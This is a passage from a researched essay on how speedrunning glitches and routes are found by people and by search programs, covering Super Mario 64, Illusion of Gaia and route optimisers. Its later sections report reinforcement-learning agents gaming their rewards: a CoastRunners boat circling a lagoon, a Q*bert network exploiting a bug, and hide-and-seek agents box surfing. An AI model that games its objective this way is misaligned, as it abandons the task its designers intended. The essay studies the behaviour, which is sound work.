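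Standard algorithms could search for the quickest path through the map if those times were fixed, but items change them. In *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, many runs begin with a detour to collect bombchus, a kind of moving bomb. Many categories don't require them, but they allow glitches that later save more time than the detour takes. The time for a later arrow therefore depends on what the player has already done.

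One solution is to include the player's possessions in each point on the map, so that being at a door with bombchus and being there without them are different points. The times are then fixed again, but the map grows very quickly because it needs a separate point for every combination of location, items, quantities and time of day. Since the player can keep collecting supplies, the map could become infinite. The paper suggests evolutionary algorithms and learning agents as ways around this, but it doesn't test them.

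The approach works better in a small game. In September 2020, a TAS maker used it to plan a run of *The Adventures of Captain Comic*, a 1988 DOS platform game. The hero has to find three treasures, and the route also uses a key, boots and a wand. These six items give at most 64 inventories. Each point on the map also included the hero's location, the direction he faced, where he would come back to life, and whether a glitch that lets him hover after dying was active.

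A program produced a first version of the map by assuming that the hero could move between any two points in a stage. The TAS maker then went through the stages, removing impossible moves and marking those that needed boots, the wand or a hover. This took nearly five hours, and the best route kept changing as the map improved. At first, the optimiser finished the game without the boots or the wand, by making moves that are impossible in the real game. Correcting one stage made the wand worth collecting, and correcting another did the same for the boots.

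The final route differed from both human proposals, one by a player called Kabuto and the other from the TAS maker's own live run. It took the crown first, as Kabuto had suggested, but made a detour for the boots, as in the live run. It also used six deliberate deaths, three to start hovering and three to return quickly to an earlier point. When the TAS maker removed the boots from the map, the optimiser chose essentially Kabuto's route, which was only 12 ticks of the game's clock, or 1.3 seconds, slower.

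Those times were minimum estimates, so the ranking could still change once someone measured the moves in an emulator. To check the best route, the TAS maker can measure every move on it, enter the real times and run the optimiser again. If an exact optimiser still picks the same route, no other route on the map can beat it, because correcting the minimum estimates on other routes can only make those routes slower.

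This still proves nothing about moves missing from the map. When the TAS maker removed the hover glitch, the estimated minimum rose from 3,125 ticks to 4,993, a difference of more than three minutes. The optimiser then produced the same route as two existing live runs, which suggests that the map was fairly accurate. But the optimiser would never have found hovering if someone hadn't added it to the map.

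*Automating Speedrun Routing* describes two earlier planners that also relied heavily on their makers. For *The Elder Scrolls III: Morrowind*, a large role-playing game, the player Iškovs mapped out how the quests depend on one another and used a program that repeatedly altered routes and kept the improvements. He then made many more adjustments by hand. For the racing game *TrackMania Nations Forever*, the player JaV treated a track's checkpoints as cities in a travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest trip through a set of places. JaV removed implausible connections, used a genetic algorithm to search for a good order, and drove the resulting routes to test them. The method led to faster times on the game's leaderboard.

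Lafond proved that even a simplified version of choosing the best order for *Mega Man* stages belongs to a class of problems for which computer scientists expect no efficient general method. But *Mega Man 2* has only eight stages to put in order, so a computer could check all 40,320 possible orders in moments. The harder part for a speedrunner is working out how much time each weapon saves in each stage.

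### A good route on paper can be a poor one in the game

A route planner leaves things out to keep its map small, and sometimes those things affect the run. For a run of the first level of NES *Pac-Man*, eien86 used a route that the mathematician Matthew Scroggs had calculated by treating the maze as a Chinese postman problem, which is to find the shortest walk that covers every street at least once. According to the notes on TASVideos, the calculation ignores the ghosts, which can kill Pac-Man or hold him up for half a second when he eats one. eien86 flipped the route from left to right to avoid the first two ghosts. He then found that a player called Randil had already made a much faster run with a better route.

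He gave Randil's route to JaffarPlus instead. His notes on TASVideos give the reward for each state as

r = 1000 × (pellets eaten in the planned order) − (distance to the next pellet)

The distance is the number of steps across plus the number of steps up or down. Eating the next pellet on the list adds 1,000, which outweighs any difference in distance, so distance matters only between states with the same number of pellets eaten. Pellets eaten out of order earn nothing. The program can therefore search for the best moment for each turn and a way past the ghosts, but it isn't rewarded for finding a better order. An earlier version of the notes on TASVideos has a plus sign before the distance, which would have rewarded staying away from the next pellet if the program had used it.

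A TAS of the text adventure *Zork I* divides the work differently. In *Investigation of page table dynamics*, Sand types commands such as "go up" through a script that deals with luck. When a command has a bad result, the script goes back and retries it with different capital letters, which changes the game's random numbers. One route passes through nine dark rooms in a row, with a 79% chance of a monster attacking on each move between them. If the script can retry each move separately, it needs about five attempts per move on average.

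The script doesn't choose the route. Sand cut the run from 25,139 frames to 18,494 by trying different commands and different orders for the hero to visit places, including one plan that crosses a mine without a lamp.

*Zork I* also shows why improving each part of a run separately can fail. Sand saved 3 frames in a fight with a thief by allowing only the game's quicker messages, but the run was 32 frames slower by the end. The game is too big for the computer's memory, so it keeps loading some parts from disk and discarding others. Because a counter overflows, the game sometimes discards a part it has just used, and the change to the fight altered which parts it had to reload later.

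### Who supplies what

The table compares these programs with Bobo's script from the previous section. "Fastest" here means the fastest possible way to do what the person wanted.

| Program | What the person supplies | What the program decides | Is the result certain to be the fastest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bobo's script | The objective, the buttons, the number of presses and the windows of time | The exact frame for each press and release | Only among the timings in the windows, and only by the chosen measure |
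| JaffarPlus | A starting state, rules, a reward and usually a route | The input at each step, and occasionally a new glitch | Usually not, because it drops states when memory fills; eien86 claims a proof for one level on a fixed route |
| Scattershot | Not explained in the forum thread | Inputs in *Super Mario 64*; the method is not explained | No, because it can't try every position of the stick |
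| *Captain Comic* route optimiser | The possible moves, the items they need, known glitches and estimated times | The order of places, items and deliberate deaths | Not until someone measures the times, and then only among routes on the map |
| *Morrowind* planner | The links between quests, and adjustments by hand | A draft order for the quests | No, because it tries only some of the possible orders |
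| *TrackMania* planner | The checkpoints, the plausible connections and test drives | The order of the checkpoints | No, because a genetic algorithm can miss the best order |
| *Zork I* script | The route and the commands | When to type, and which letters to capitalise | No, because it doesn't search for a better route, and a lucky result now can cost time later |

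## Which discoveries came from people, and which from search?

The best-documented discoveries only partly fit the common view that people find the glitches and programs polish the timing. The programs described so far do mostly improve play that people have already planned, but programs have also found a few glitches, people have done some very fine polishing by hand, and some glitches turned up by accident before anyone understood them.

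### The door in the moat

In *Super Mario 64*, Mario normally has to beat the villain Bowser to win the key to the castle's basement. But the basement also has a door at the bottom of the moat. If Mario could open it while it was still underwater, he could skip the first key, along with a stage and a boss fight. In an old chat that the makers of a 2016 run quote in their notes on TASVideos, a player called AKA says that the only way to improve the game any further is to open this door, "which is impossible".

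Years earlier, players had used modified copies of the game to show that Mario could open the door underwater if he was running, and that he had exactly one frame in which to do it. But they knew of no way to do this in the unmodified game, because the shape of the castle grounds seemed to keep Mario from reaching the door in the right state.

In 2015, Tyler Kehne discovered the missing piece, which he called parallel universes. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the game stores Mario's position as a 32-bit floating-point number but converts it to a 16-bit integer when it checks for collisions. A 16-bit integer has only 65,536 values, so if Mario is 65,536 units to one side of a floor, the check gives the same result as if he were standing on it. The level is therefore surrounded by invisible copies of itself. Mario needs enormous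 speed to reach one, and he can build it by long-jumping backwards repeatedly, because the programmers limited his forward speed but not his backward speed.

Kehne is a programmer, and he found the glitch by studying how the game works, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *How Tool-Assisted Speedrunning Reveals The Inner-Life Of Video Games*. He saw at once that it might open the moat door, but it took the team several more steps to get a usable route:

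- Kehne worked out a method that goes through a small side level called Vanish Cap Under the Moat. He and a player called sonicpacker showed that it worked, but it required 10 stars, and the fastest runs collected none.
- To enter the side level without stars, Mario had to pass through the full depth of the water in one frame. The height of his jump depends on his speed, and a very large backward speed moves him far enough vertically. SilentSlayers and sonicpacker surveyed the castle grounds for places to build up that speed and found one across the lake. Kehne then worked out how to steer Mario from there to a suitable place to jump.
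- When the run was nearly finished, Kehne found a simpler start on the near side of the lake. It was about 4 seconds faster, so the team dropped a route that had taken them a great deal of work.

While testing this, Kehne found a second glitch, the overflow jump, which saved about 2 seconds in a different stage. The finished run, called "1 Key", takes about 4 minutes 22 seconds. Kotaku Australia reported that it beat the previous record by 39.10 seconds.

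In its notes, the team credits each of these steps to named players and mentions no search program. A program that scored Mario on his progress towards the door would have had trouble with this route, because he runs away from the castle, builds up speed backwards, enters a side level and then falls out of it. The route looks bad for much longer than the *Castlevania* bat jump, which looks bad only for a moment.

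A search on an emulator could also have produced a route that fails on a real console. The Nintendo 64 crashes when it converts a number too large for a four-byte integer, but the emulators did not. Kehne and several testers first found ways around these crashes by trial and error. Peter Fedak later identified the cause by making the console write its crash data to a save file. The run includes precautions that would only waste time on an emulator, such as taking 6 frames to switch the camera so that it stays inside the real map.

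### One frame at the clock

People also used algebra to polish part of the same run. Near the end, Mario races up the castle's second floor with a large backward speed, which he has to turn into forward speed. A punch does this, but if it hits a wall, he recoils and loses the speed. TAS makers had him punch at the corner of a clock, where the punch somehow missed. When sonicpacker tried to reproduce the best version of this trick from earlier runs, he couldn't, and neither could Kehne, who decided to find out why it worked.

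The game tests a point 50 units in front of Mario. If that point is within 5 units of a wall, the punch connects. Let d be Mario's distance from the wall and Δθ the angle between the direction he faces and a line straight at the wall. He hits the wall when

d ≤ 5 + 50 cos Δθ

A Mario who faces the wall almost squarely therefore has to be nearly 55 units away to miss it. But the game only pushes him out to 50 units. At the clock, a second, slanted wall provides the rest. When Mario runs sideways into it, it pushes him back and also slightly away from the first wall. The further he runs into it, the bigger the push, so he needs a certain minimum speed. From the positions of the two walls, Kehne calculated it as

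minimum speed = 103 (cos Δθ − 0.9) / sin Δθ

The 0.9 is there because at an angle of about 25.8 degrees, whose cosine is 0.9, Mario would miss the wall from 50 units away without any extra push. The sin Δθ is in the denominator because only a small part of his speed carries him sideways.

Mario's speed also can't exceed 400 / cos Δθ. The game moves him in four steps per frame, and if one step takes him 100 units towards the first wall, he passes through it.

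A straighter angle is better because Mario drifts less to the side afterwards and can spend more of his input on gaining speed. The game divides a full circle into 65,536 units of angle, and the notes give these limits, rounded here:

| Angle in game units | Degrees | Minimum speed | Maximum speed | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −320 (earlier runs) | 1.76 | 334.2 | 400.2 | Yes |
| −304 | 1.67 | 351.9 | 400.2 | Yes |
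| −288 | 1.58 | 371.7 | 400.2 | Yes |
| −272 (the 2016 run) | 1.49 | 393.7 | 400.1 | Yes, barely |
| −256 | 1.41 | 418.4 | 400.1 | No |

At −256 the minimum speed is higher than the maximum, so no speed works. At −272 the maximum is about 6.5 units above the minimum, but Mario loses 1 unit of speed on each of the dozen or so frames of the punch. That would leave him too slow, but the punch can hit a wall only during part of its animation, and he still has a speed of about 395 when that part ends.

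Earlier runs reached the clock at a speed of 390.1, which is too slow for −272. To arrive at nearly 400, Mario needs a backward speed of about 458 at a door further back, where earlier runs had 439. The moves available for slowing down cut his speed by either 20% or 2%, and from the usual starting speed of 710, no combination came close to 458 without losing frames. Kehne discovered that Mario could start at about 670 instead. Starting slower loses no time, because the steps limit him to about 410 units per frame either way. He then reaches the door at 457.9 and the clock at 399.3.

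sonicpacker then redid the rest of the climb, and Mario reached the next stage one frame earlier.

A search script that started just before the clock, at the old speed, could at best have found −288. To find −272, it would have had to go back to the start of the climb and accept a lower speed there, which a score based on speed would have penalized. The calculation also shows that this kind of clock punch can't work at −256, which failed attempts alone could never prove. It doesn't rule out a quite different way up the stairs.

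### Improvements since 2016

A later submission on TASVideos credits individual players with a series of small savings that totaled 24.5 frames by November 2019. A program could easily miss some of them. In May 2019, IsaacA changed the camera, which added 5 frames of input but removed 8 frames of lag. Emulators didn't show the same lag, so a program running on one would have scored the change as a loss. IsaacA could make the change because another player, rcombs, had recorded exactly where a real console lagged.

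A single discovery then saved 149 frames, or nearly 5 seconds. The player bad_boot had been trying to finish a different stage without pressing the A button, which makes Mario jump. Speed didn't matter for that challenge. bad_boot found that under certain conditions the game starts to squash Mario but then pushes him out, leaving him standing idle but with all his speed. Players call this a squish cancel. Kehne saw that a squish cancel on the axle of a rotating platform in the last stage could turn backward speed into forward speed, which would allow a gigantic jump. dabs carried out the plan. The trick loses time at first because Mario has to wait for the axle to turn to the right position.

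Search programs have also been used on *Super Mario 64*. Alyosha and colleagues discuss one of them, Scattershot, in a thread about its success on Whomp's Fortress, where it beat people on a stage they had already optimised. That fits the common view well, and nobody in the thread credits the program with a new glitch. Another member reports a further 47 frames saved on the 1 Key route, but doesn't credit Scattershot with the saving.

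### A platform that takes three days to rise

One discovery in the challenge of finishing *Super Mario 64* without pressing A came from neither insight nor search. In the stage Bowser in the Fire Sea, players could not get past a pole without an A press. In 2018 a player called Andru left the game running overnight on a Wii, a later Nintendo console, and found that some platforms had risen into the air. Mario could use them to bypass the pole, as Nintendo Life's *A Newly Found Super Mario 64 Glitch Takes Three Whole Days* (2018) reports.

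Dolphin (2018), the project behind a Wii emulator, traced the cause to rounding. The platforms are meant to bob up and down on the lava. The game calculates their movement as a 64-bit number and then converts it to a 32-bit one. The Nintendo 64 rounds to the nearest value, which keeps the platforms in place. The Wii version does the conversion in a way that the processor's documentation leaves undefined, and the processor drops the extra digits, which moves the result slightly towards zero each time. The platforms start below height zero, so they very slowly rise.

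A player called Marbler used the trick in May 2024 to finish the game with no A presses. According to Automaton's *Super Mario 64 was just beaten without pressing the A button*, the run took 86 hours 48 minutes 30 seconds, and he spent about 78 of those hours waiting for the platforms. In an interview carried by Gizmodo Australia, Marbler explains that the wait would have been about eight days without another trick. After six hours he touched the lava, which threw Mario upwards, and landed immediately in a way that stored the upward speed for later. He then left the game alone for 72 more hours.

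A search script would miss this because its attempts are too short. Bobo's script tried attempts of 90 frames, and the platform's rise takes 78 hours, or about 8.4 million frames. If the platform rises steadily, it covers roughly one part in 94,000 of the distance in one attempt, while also bobbing up and down. A script that measured the platform's height would record the bobbing rather than the rise.

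The player mostly presses nothing, so the number of possible inputs isn't the obstacle here. On an emulator running at a hundred times normal speed, someone who suspected the drift could have checked it in about 47 minutes. But a search program has to be given some reason to continue when the first hour of waiting shows nothing useful. A program like JaffarPlus, which discards repeated states, might cut off the wait immediately. If its user left the platform's exact height out of the hash, every frame of Mario standing still would count as the same state.

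Before June 2018, even an unlimited search on Dolphin would not have found the trick, because the emulator took a shortcut that rounded numbers as the game's programmers had presumably intended, so the platforms stayed put. Players reported in the Dolphin bug report *Rounding differences in SM64 (VC) (JIT bug)* that this prevented them from making a TAS of the trick, and the developers then corrected the emulator.

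Marbler performed the full run live before anyone had made a tool-assisted version. The *Super Mario 64* community expects a TAS to play back on a console, and he says the Wii version's technical problems make this practically impossible for all but very short runs. He had to find other ways to control the game's randomness. Near the end, an enemy called Chuckya throws Mario in one of 32 directions, and at first only one worked. Chuckya turns round for 15 frames when it is about to leave the map, and Marbler used this to delay the throw until there was floor in front of it. This made 16 directions work. Two more happened to keep Mario alive, which raised Marbler's chance of success to 18 in 32, or about 56%.

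### Finishing a game by damaging its save file

A TAS of *Illusion of Gaia*, a 1990s adventure game for the SNES, depends on knowing how the game checks its saved data. *Beating Illusion of Gaia in 17 Minutes* gives the run's time as 16:48 from power-on to the last button press. The live record at the time was 1:18:09. Live runners start and stop the clock at different points, and by their method the TAS takes 16:27. It is much faster because it uses an exploit to skip nearly all of the game. The exploit seems to need timing too precise for a live player.

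The game protects each save file with a checksum, a number calculated from the data that should stop matching if the data is damaged. One half of the checksum adds up all the 16-bit words in the file. The other half combines them with XOR, which records for each of the 16 bit positions whether an odd or even number of words have a 1 there. Each half also includes a fixed number. If a 1 moves from one word to the same position in another, the total stays the same because the first word loses exactly what the second gains. The XOR stays the same too, because the number of 1s in that position hasn't changed, so the damaged file passes the check.

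A TAS maker can produce this damage by resetting the console while it is saving, so that the start of the file is new and the rest is old. The first use of the exploit in the run turns one item, a Red Jewel, into two:

1. The hero picks up a Red Jewel, moves it to the last of his 16 item slots and saves. The file also records that he has taken the jewel from its hiding place.
2. He moves the jewel to the first slot and saves again, but a reset interrupts the save just after the first slot. The file now has the new jewel in the first slot and the old one in the last. The checksum no longer matches, and the menu treats the file as empty.
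3. The player starts copying a fresh save file over the damaged one and resets again as soon as the copy has erased the record of taking the jewel. That record was a 1 in the same bit position as the extra jewel, so the checksum matches again.

The hero now has two jewels and can collect the original one again. The run combines several such swaps to reach 50 jewels after 8 trips around the first town and 14 resets. A character who collects jewels rewards the hero with a trip to his mansion, and its front door leads to the last floor of the final tower.

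The TAS maker credits Raeven0 with discovering the exploit and mentions no search program. solarcell007, who held the live record, explained how to skip a short cutscene at a doorway. The skip itself saves only a few frames, but without it the hero would need another trip around town to keep the checksum right, which would take about half a minute.

A program would need more than a jewel count to find this exploit. Its list of inputs would have to include resets in the middle of a frame, and it would have to continue from a save file that appears not to exist. Once people understood the exploit, choosing which jewels to duplicate, and in what order, became a planning problem. A route optimiser like the one for *Captain Comic* might have helped.

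In *Final Fantasy VI*, another SNES game, players discovered in May 2015 that losing 52 times in a row on the world map makes the game behave strangely. It often freezes, but sometimes it plays the wrong cutscene. Search scripts often discard any attempt in which the hero dies, and a script that did so would miss this exploit. The makers of one tool-assisted run used it to finish the game in 32 minutes 54 seconds, more than two and a half hours faster than before, according to the run's notes on TASVideos.

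### What kinds of mistake do these glitches exploit?

A few famous runs may not be typical, so a larger collection is useful. Forward and colleagues took 237 glitches from the Super Mario Wiki, a fan-written encyclopedia, and classified each by the kind of programming mistake that seemed to cause it. The glitches came from four *Mario* games. For the categories, they used a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and added seven of their own. One author classified the glitches in the three older games and another classified those in *Super Mario 64*, then they settled the final categories with the other authors.

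The largest group, 107 glitches or 45%, involves what the study calls time and state. In these, the game does things in the wrong order, or fails to clear or recheck something when the situation changes. The wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.* is an ordering error. Another glitch in the group lets Mario pass through doors in *Super Mario 64*. He picks up a rabbit, stands with his back to the door and puts the rabbit down. The game then moves him back a few pixels without checking what is behind him.

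The 45% depends heavily on *Super Mario 64*, which supplied 115 of the glitches. Its share was 54%, compared with 37% for the other three games together. The researchers reproduced all but three of the glitches in the older games but none in *Super Mario 64*, because they say they lacked the skill. They also judged causes from what happened on screen, without reading the games' code. Another team could reasonably have sorted some glitches differently.

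A category's share of glitches also doesn't measure how useful those glitches are. Errors in checking and representing data account for only 5% of the *Super Mario 64* glitches, but they include parallel universes, which made the 1 Key run possible.

The categories are also a poor guide to which glitches a program could find. The trick with the rabbit takes a few seconds, so a search that started in the right place might well find it. In another glitch from the same group, Mario triggers a race against the character Koopa the Quick while Mario is in mid-air. The clock starts only when he lands, so he can fly from cannon to cannon to the finish and win in zero seconds. A short search would show no benefit from continuing after the first cannon.

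Forward and colleagues remark that glitch hunters don't typically use fuzzing or symbolic execution, two standard ways of finding software bugs. Fuzzing feeds a program many random or altered inputs and watches for crashes and other faults. Symbolic execution treats the inputs as unknowns and works out which values would lead to a given part of the code. The study doesn't measure how often hunters use either method, so the remark is an impression. It is plausible, but TAS makers have for years used bots that press random buttons, which is close to fuzzing.

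### Glitches that a program found first

Programs have found, or helped to find, at least two glitches. JaffarPlus found the careful-step glitch in the NES *Prince of Persia*, and a bot helped to find the clip in *Pac-in-Time*. A program that tries many inputs on every frame is well suited to finding the *Prince of Persia* glitch, because the glitch takes one unusual combination of buttons and its effect appears almost at once.

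Many other glitches came from chance, followed by a lot of human work:

| Glitch | How it first appeared | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapping round the screen in *Super Mario Land* | A TAS maker met it by chance while playing | It became useful only in a later run, where it saved about a second |
| Opening the debug menu in *EarthBound* | The same TAS maker saw other people's videos of a related glitch | Extensive testing made it reliable, and two runs followed |
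| Barrier Skip in *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker* | Players had suspected for years that it was possible, and then someone did it by accident | It took further years to reproduce |
| The vanishing bob-omb in *Super Mario 64* | A speedrunner recorded a walking bomb disappearing and reappearing nearby | Players recreated it and explained it |

The first two come from the forum thread *Your glitch discoveries*, where the TAS maker answered repeated questions about how they had found certain bugs.

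Rock Paper Shotgun describes how Scott Buchanan, a TAS maker known as pannenkoek2012, helped explain the bob-omb glitch. At first, he and several others tried to copy the video without knowing which details mattered. Then Buchanan remembered a different glitch, in which any other object Mario puts down while holding his cap appears somewhere else. He and Kehne worked out that the game records where Mario last held an object. If Mario grabs the bomb and bumps his head on the same frame, he drops it before the game can update this record, so the bomb appears at the old position.

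A search program might have reproduced the event from a savestate, given enough attempts, but it wouldn't have explained the event. With the explanation, Buchanan could use the same trick in other places to avoid pressing A.

People can also spend a long time looking for something that isn't there. When a streamer's Mario shot upwards in *Super Mario 64*, Buchanan offered $1,000 to anyone who could reproduce it. He later found that changing one bit of Mario's height from 1 to 0 gave the same result, and many players now think that a cosmic ray or a faulty cartridge flipped the bit. Xander, a member of the TASVideos forum, argues that no controller input could have flipped it and suggests that anyone who disagrees try every nine-second input sequence. At the earlier figure of 2⁷⁵⁰ sequences per second of play, there are 2⁶⁷⁵⁰ of them.

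### Why the record favours people

Written accounts may overstate the importance of human insight. Most come from the notes that accompany a successful run, which describe what worked. The 1 Key notes mention a few failures, such as an attempt to replace the clock punch with a jump kick, but only because the team eventually improved that part of the run. Failed searches get even less attention, because if a bot runs for a week and finds nothing, there is no run to submit and little to write about.

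Programs can also come across glitches without anyone noticing. When JaffarPlus discards an attempt, it normally loses any strange event in it, even one that would have been valuable in another level. A person who saw the same event might remember it for years, as Buchanan did with the cap.

Accidents are missing from the record for a similar reason. Andru's platforms became famous because players had been looking for a way past that pole and recognised the solution when they saw it. Someone may well have left the game running before and thought nothing of a platform in an odd place. The wiki that Forward and colleagues used has the same bias, since it contains only glitches that someone noticed and thought worth describing.

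People also had a long head start, because millions of them played these games for years before anyone ran a large search program on them. The 1 Key run appeared in 2016, five years before eien86 published his *Prince of Persia* run. Players also keep looking when they believe there is something to find. In a 2016 chat preserved on TASVideos, the TAS maker ais523 says they assume almost any game has a glitch that lets the player run arbitrary code, and Masterjun agrees about SNES games at least. One exploit that followed took months of work to change a single extra memory address.

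A count of discoveries would therefore be a poor measure of how good people and programs are at finding glitches. A fairer test would give both the same unfamiliar game and the same amount of time, and record every failed attempt. None of these accounts describes such a test.

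## What exploits do reward-maximising agents find, and how do they differ from speedrunners' exploits?

Reinforcement learning experiments come close to one half of that test. The agent starts with no knowledge of the game and, in most experiments, no list of tricks to try. It has only a reward to increase. Researchers have described some of the resulting exploits in detail, including how they trained the agent and what it scored.

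### The boat that stopped racing

Most players of the boat-racing game CoastRunners try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that they assumed the score would still reflect how well a player raced, so they used it as the reward and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

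The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it arrived just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, it scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than a boat could score by completing the course normally. Clark and Amodei don't name the learning algorithm or give the raw scores, so this is a well-described anecdote about one agent.

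The agent didn't need a glitch, because the targets reappear by design. The fault was in using the score as a stand-in for racing. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, which means extra reward along the way that makes a task easier to learn. (The points were actually the game's own, but they had the same effect.) Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based". To make it so, the researcher picks a function Φ that measures how promising each state is, such as distance along the course, and pays

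γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

for each move, where γ is the agent's discount factor, explained below. If γ is 1, a boat that goes round in a circle loses exactly as much as it gains. The targets in the lagoon never took any points back.

### A million points in *Q\*bert*

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained programs to play eight Atari games with an evolution strategy. This method is older than modern reinforcement learning and works differently, but it also does nothing except raise a score. The player is a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, which turns recent screen images into joystick actions. Training repeats four steps:

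1. Make 798 copies of the network and add random noise to the numbers in each.
2. Let every copy play one game.
3. Rank the copies by score.
4. Average the best 50, giving the highest scorers the most weight, and start again from the result.

The researchers trained three networks on *Q\*bert*, each for 10 hours on 400 processors, and then had each one play 30 games:

| Network | Average score | Spread |
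|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 | ± 433,050 |
| Second | 16,673 | ± 6 |
| Third | 5,137 | ± 4,094 |

The best network had found a bug. It completes the first level and then jumps from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game fails to move on to the second level, the platforms blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million before time runs out. The researchers don't know why this happens. The network triggered the bug in only 8 of its 30 games, and those games account for almost all of its average score.

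Training also produced a second exploit, which needs no bug. The agent waits until a pursuing enemy is right next to it, then jumps off the platform. The enemy jumps after it and dies too. Killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra life, which replaces the one just lost, and the agent repeats the process. This was possible because the researchers let training games continue after the first death to allow strategies that span several lives.

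Neither exploit would help a speedrunner, since both keep the game from progressing.

### Surfing on boxes

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues built a game of hide-and-seek in a physics simulator for *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Up to three hiders play against up to three seekers in an arena with boxes and ramps, which the agents can move and lock in place. A round lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody gets any reward. After that, the hiders get +1 on each step if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Agents also lose 10 for straying too far outside the arena, and get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

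The researchers used proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and had the agents play hide-and-seek against each other. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. The seekers took another 75 million rounds to learn to climb in with a ramp, and 10 million rounds later the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. The researchers expected progress to end there.

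After 380 million rounds, or about 91 billion steps, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto it and riding it to the shelter. The simulator allows this because agents can push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground, and a box moves with the agent holding it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before they built anything. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers did not expect box surfing. They also saw hiders leave the arena behind a shield of boxes. OpenAI remarks in its summary of the project that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics in ways its builders didn't intend.

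Box surfing is much closer to a speedrunner's glitch than the lagoon exploit in CoastRunners is. The seekers exploit a mistake in the physics, but they are still trying to find hiders, which is what the researchers wanted. In CoastRunners, the game worked as its designers intended, but the agent abandoned the race.

### Why an agent keeps circling

Most reinforcement learning agents give less weight to a reward the longer they have to wait for it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a point that arrives k steps from now counts as 0.99ᵏ of a point. Suppose a boat can circle forever for 1 point every 10 steps, or finish the race in 100 steps for a single bonus of 20. The two choices are worth

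circling: 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + 0.99³⁰ + … = 0.99¹⁰ / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 9.5

finishing: 20 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.3

so the agent circles. After each lap it faces the same choice with the same values, so it never leaves.

A more patient agent has even more reason to circle, so impatience doesn't explain this behaviour. At a discount factor of 0.999, circling is worth 99.5 and finishing 18.1. No discount factor γ makes this agent finish. If x = γ¹⁰, finishing is worth 20x¹⁰ and circling is worth x / (1 − x), so finishing is better only if 20x⁹(1 − x) is more than 1. The maximum of that expression is about 0.77, at x = 0.9.

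A bonus of 30 would be enough to make the agent finish at a discount factor of 0.99 but not at 0.999. A researcher who tuned the bonus for one agent could therefore see the circling return after raising the discount factor to give later rewards more weight.

A speedrunner's objective amounts to a penalty of 1 for every step until the finish. Finishing incurs a total penalty of 100, while the penalty for circling grows without limit. With the 0.99 discount, the penalties are about 63 for finishing and 99 for circling, so finishing is still better. Hitting a target makes no difference unless it saves time.

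Speedrunners sometimes optimise proxies too. eien86 made his *Prince of Persia* run longer to get a better time on the game's own clock, although other people might care more about the run's actual length. But he chose that trade-off himself and explained it in his notes.

### What an agent is likely to stumble on

An agent has to find an exploit by trial and error, and its first attempts are more or less random. If a trick in an Atari game needs one exact sequence of actions over 20 frames, with 18 actions to choose from in each frame, there are 18²⁰ possible sequences, and random play has about a 10⁻²⁵ chance of hitting the right one. At a million attempts a second, that would take about 400 billion years on average.

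Rewards along the way make the search much shorter. If the game gave a point after every five correct frames, the agent could learn the sequence in four parts. Each part would take about 1.9 million attempts, so the whole sequence would take fewer than 8 million. The odds are also better if many slightly different sequences work, as they often do in games where most button presses have no effect.

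The agents' exploits fit this pattern. Every target in the lagoon gave points as soon as the boat hit it. Box surfing takes several steps, but the seekers had already learned to use ramps when they discovered it, and they earned a reward as soon as they saw a hider. The route to the moat door in *Super Mario 64*, which begins by running away from the castle, offers no comparable early reward.

Agents can miss ordinary behaviour for the same reason. In *Seaquest*, the player's submarine has a limited supply of oxygen. Most of the networks that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained dived to the bottom and shot left and right until their oxygen ran out. This scored far better than random play, and the researchers think the method then had trouble finding anything better.

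Researchers often shrink the search by letting the agent choose an action only once every four frames and repeating it in between, as Chrabaszcz and colleagues did in most of their games. Twenty frames then involve five choices, so random play finds a given sequence about once in 1.9 million attempts. But the agent can no longer press a button for exactly one frame, so however long it trains, it can't perform the many speedrunning tricks that require such precision.

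### Succeeding once and succeeding reliably

The *Q\*bert* network exploited its bug in 8 of 30 games. That rate would be enough for a TAS maker, who needs only one success to produce an input file.

A tool-assisted speedrun's input file is "open-loop", meaning it plays the same buttons whatever appears on the screen. A trained agent is "closed-loop" and chooses each action based on what it observes. Researchers usually vary the start of the game so that the agent can't memorise a list of buttons. Chrabaszcz and colleagues began each game with up to 30 idle actions. Baker and colleagues moved the walls and boxes between rounds, and when they reduced this variation, their agents went through fewer stages of strategy.

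Training an agent on its results over many attempts tends to remove unreliable tricks. Suppose a trick saves 10 seconds when it works and loses 5 when it fails. An agent that succeeds one time in ten loses an average of 3.5 seconds per attempt, so it should learn to avoid the trick, whereas a TAS maker would retry it until it worked.

Savestates increase this advantage. If a setup has ten steps in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, someone who has to start over after every failure will complete it about once in 10 billion attempts. With a savestate after each step, the whole setup takes about 100 tries. Agents trained in the usual way play each game from the start. Go-Explore, tested on *Montezuma's Revenge*, is an exception.

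TAS makers can also get more information about a game than these agents received. The *Q\*bert* network received four grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, while a TAS maker can read the game's memory. Baker and colleagues gave their agents the exact positions and speeds of nearby objects, except those hidden from view. During training, a second network that predicted future reward received information about the whole arena.

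A closed-loop agent has a clear advantage over an input file when the game runs a frame late, as it seems to have done in the failed *Gradius* replay. The agent can react, while the file continues with inputs that are now mistimed.

### *TrackMania*, where people have tried both

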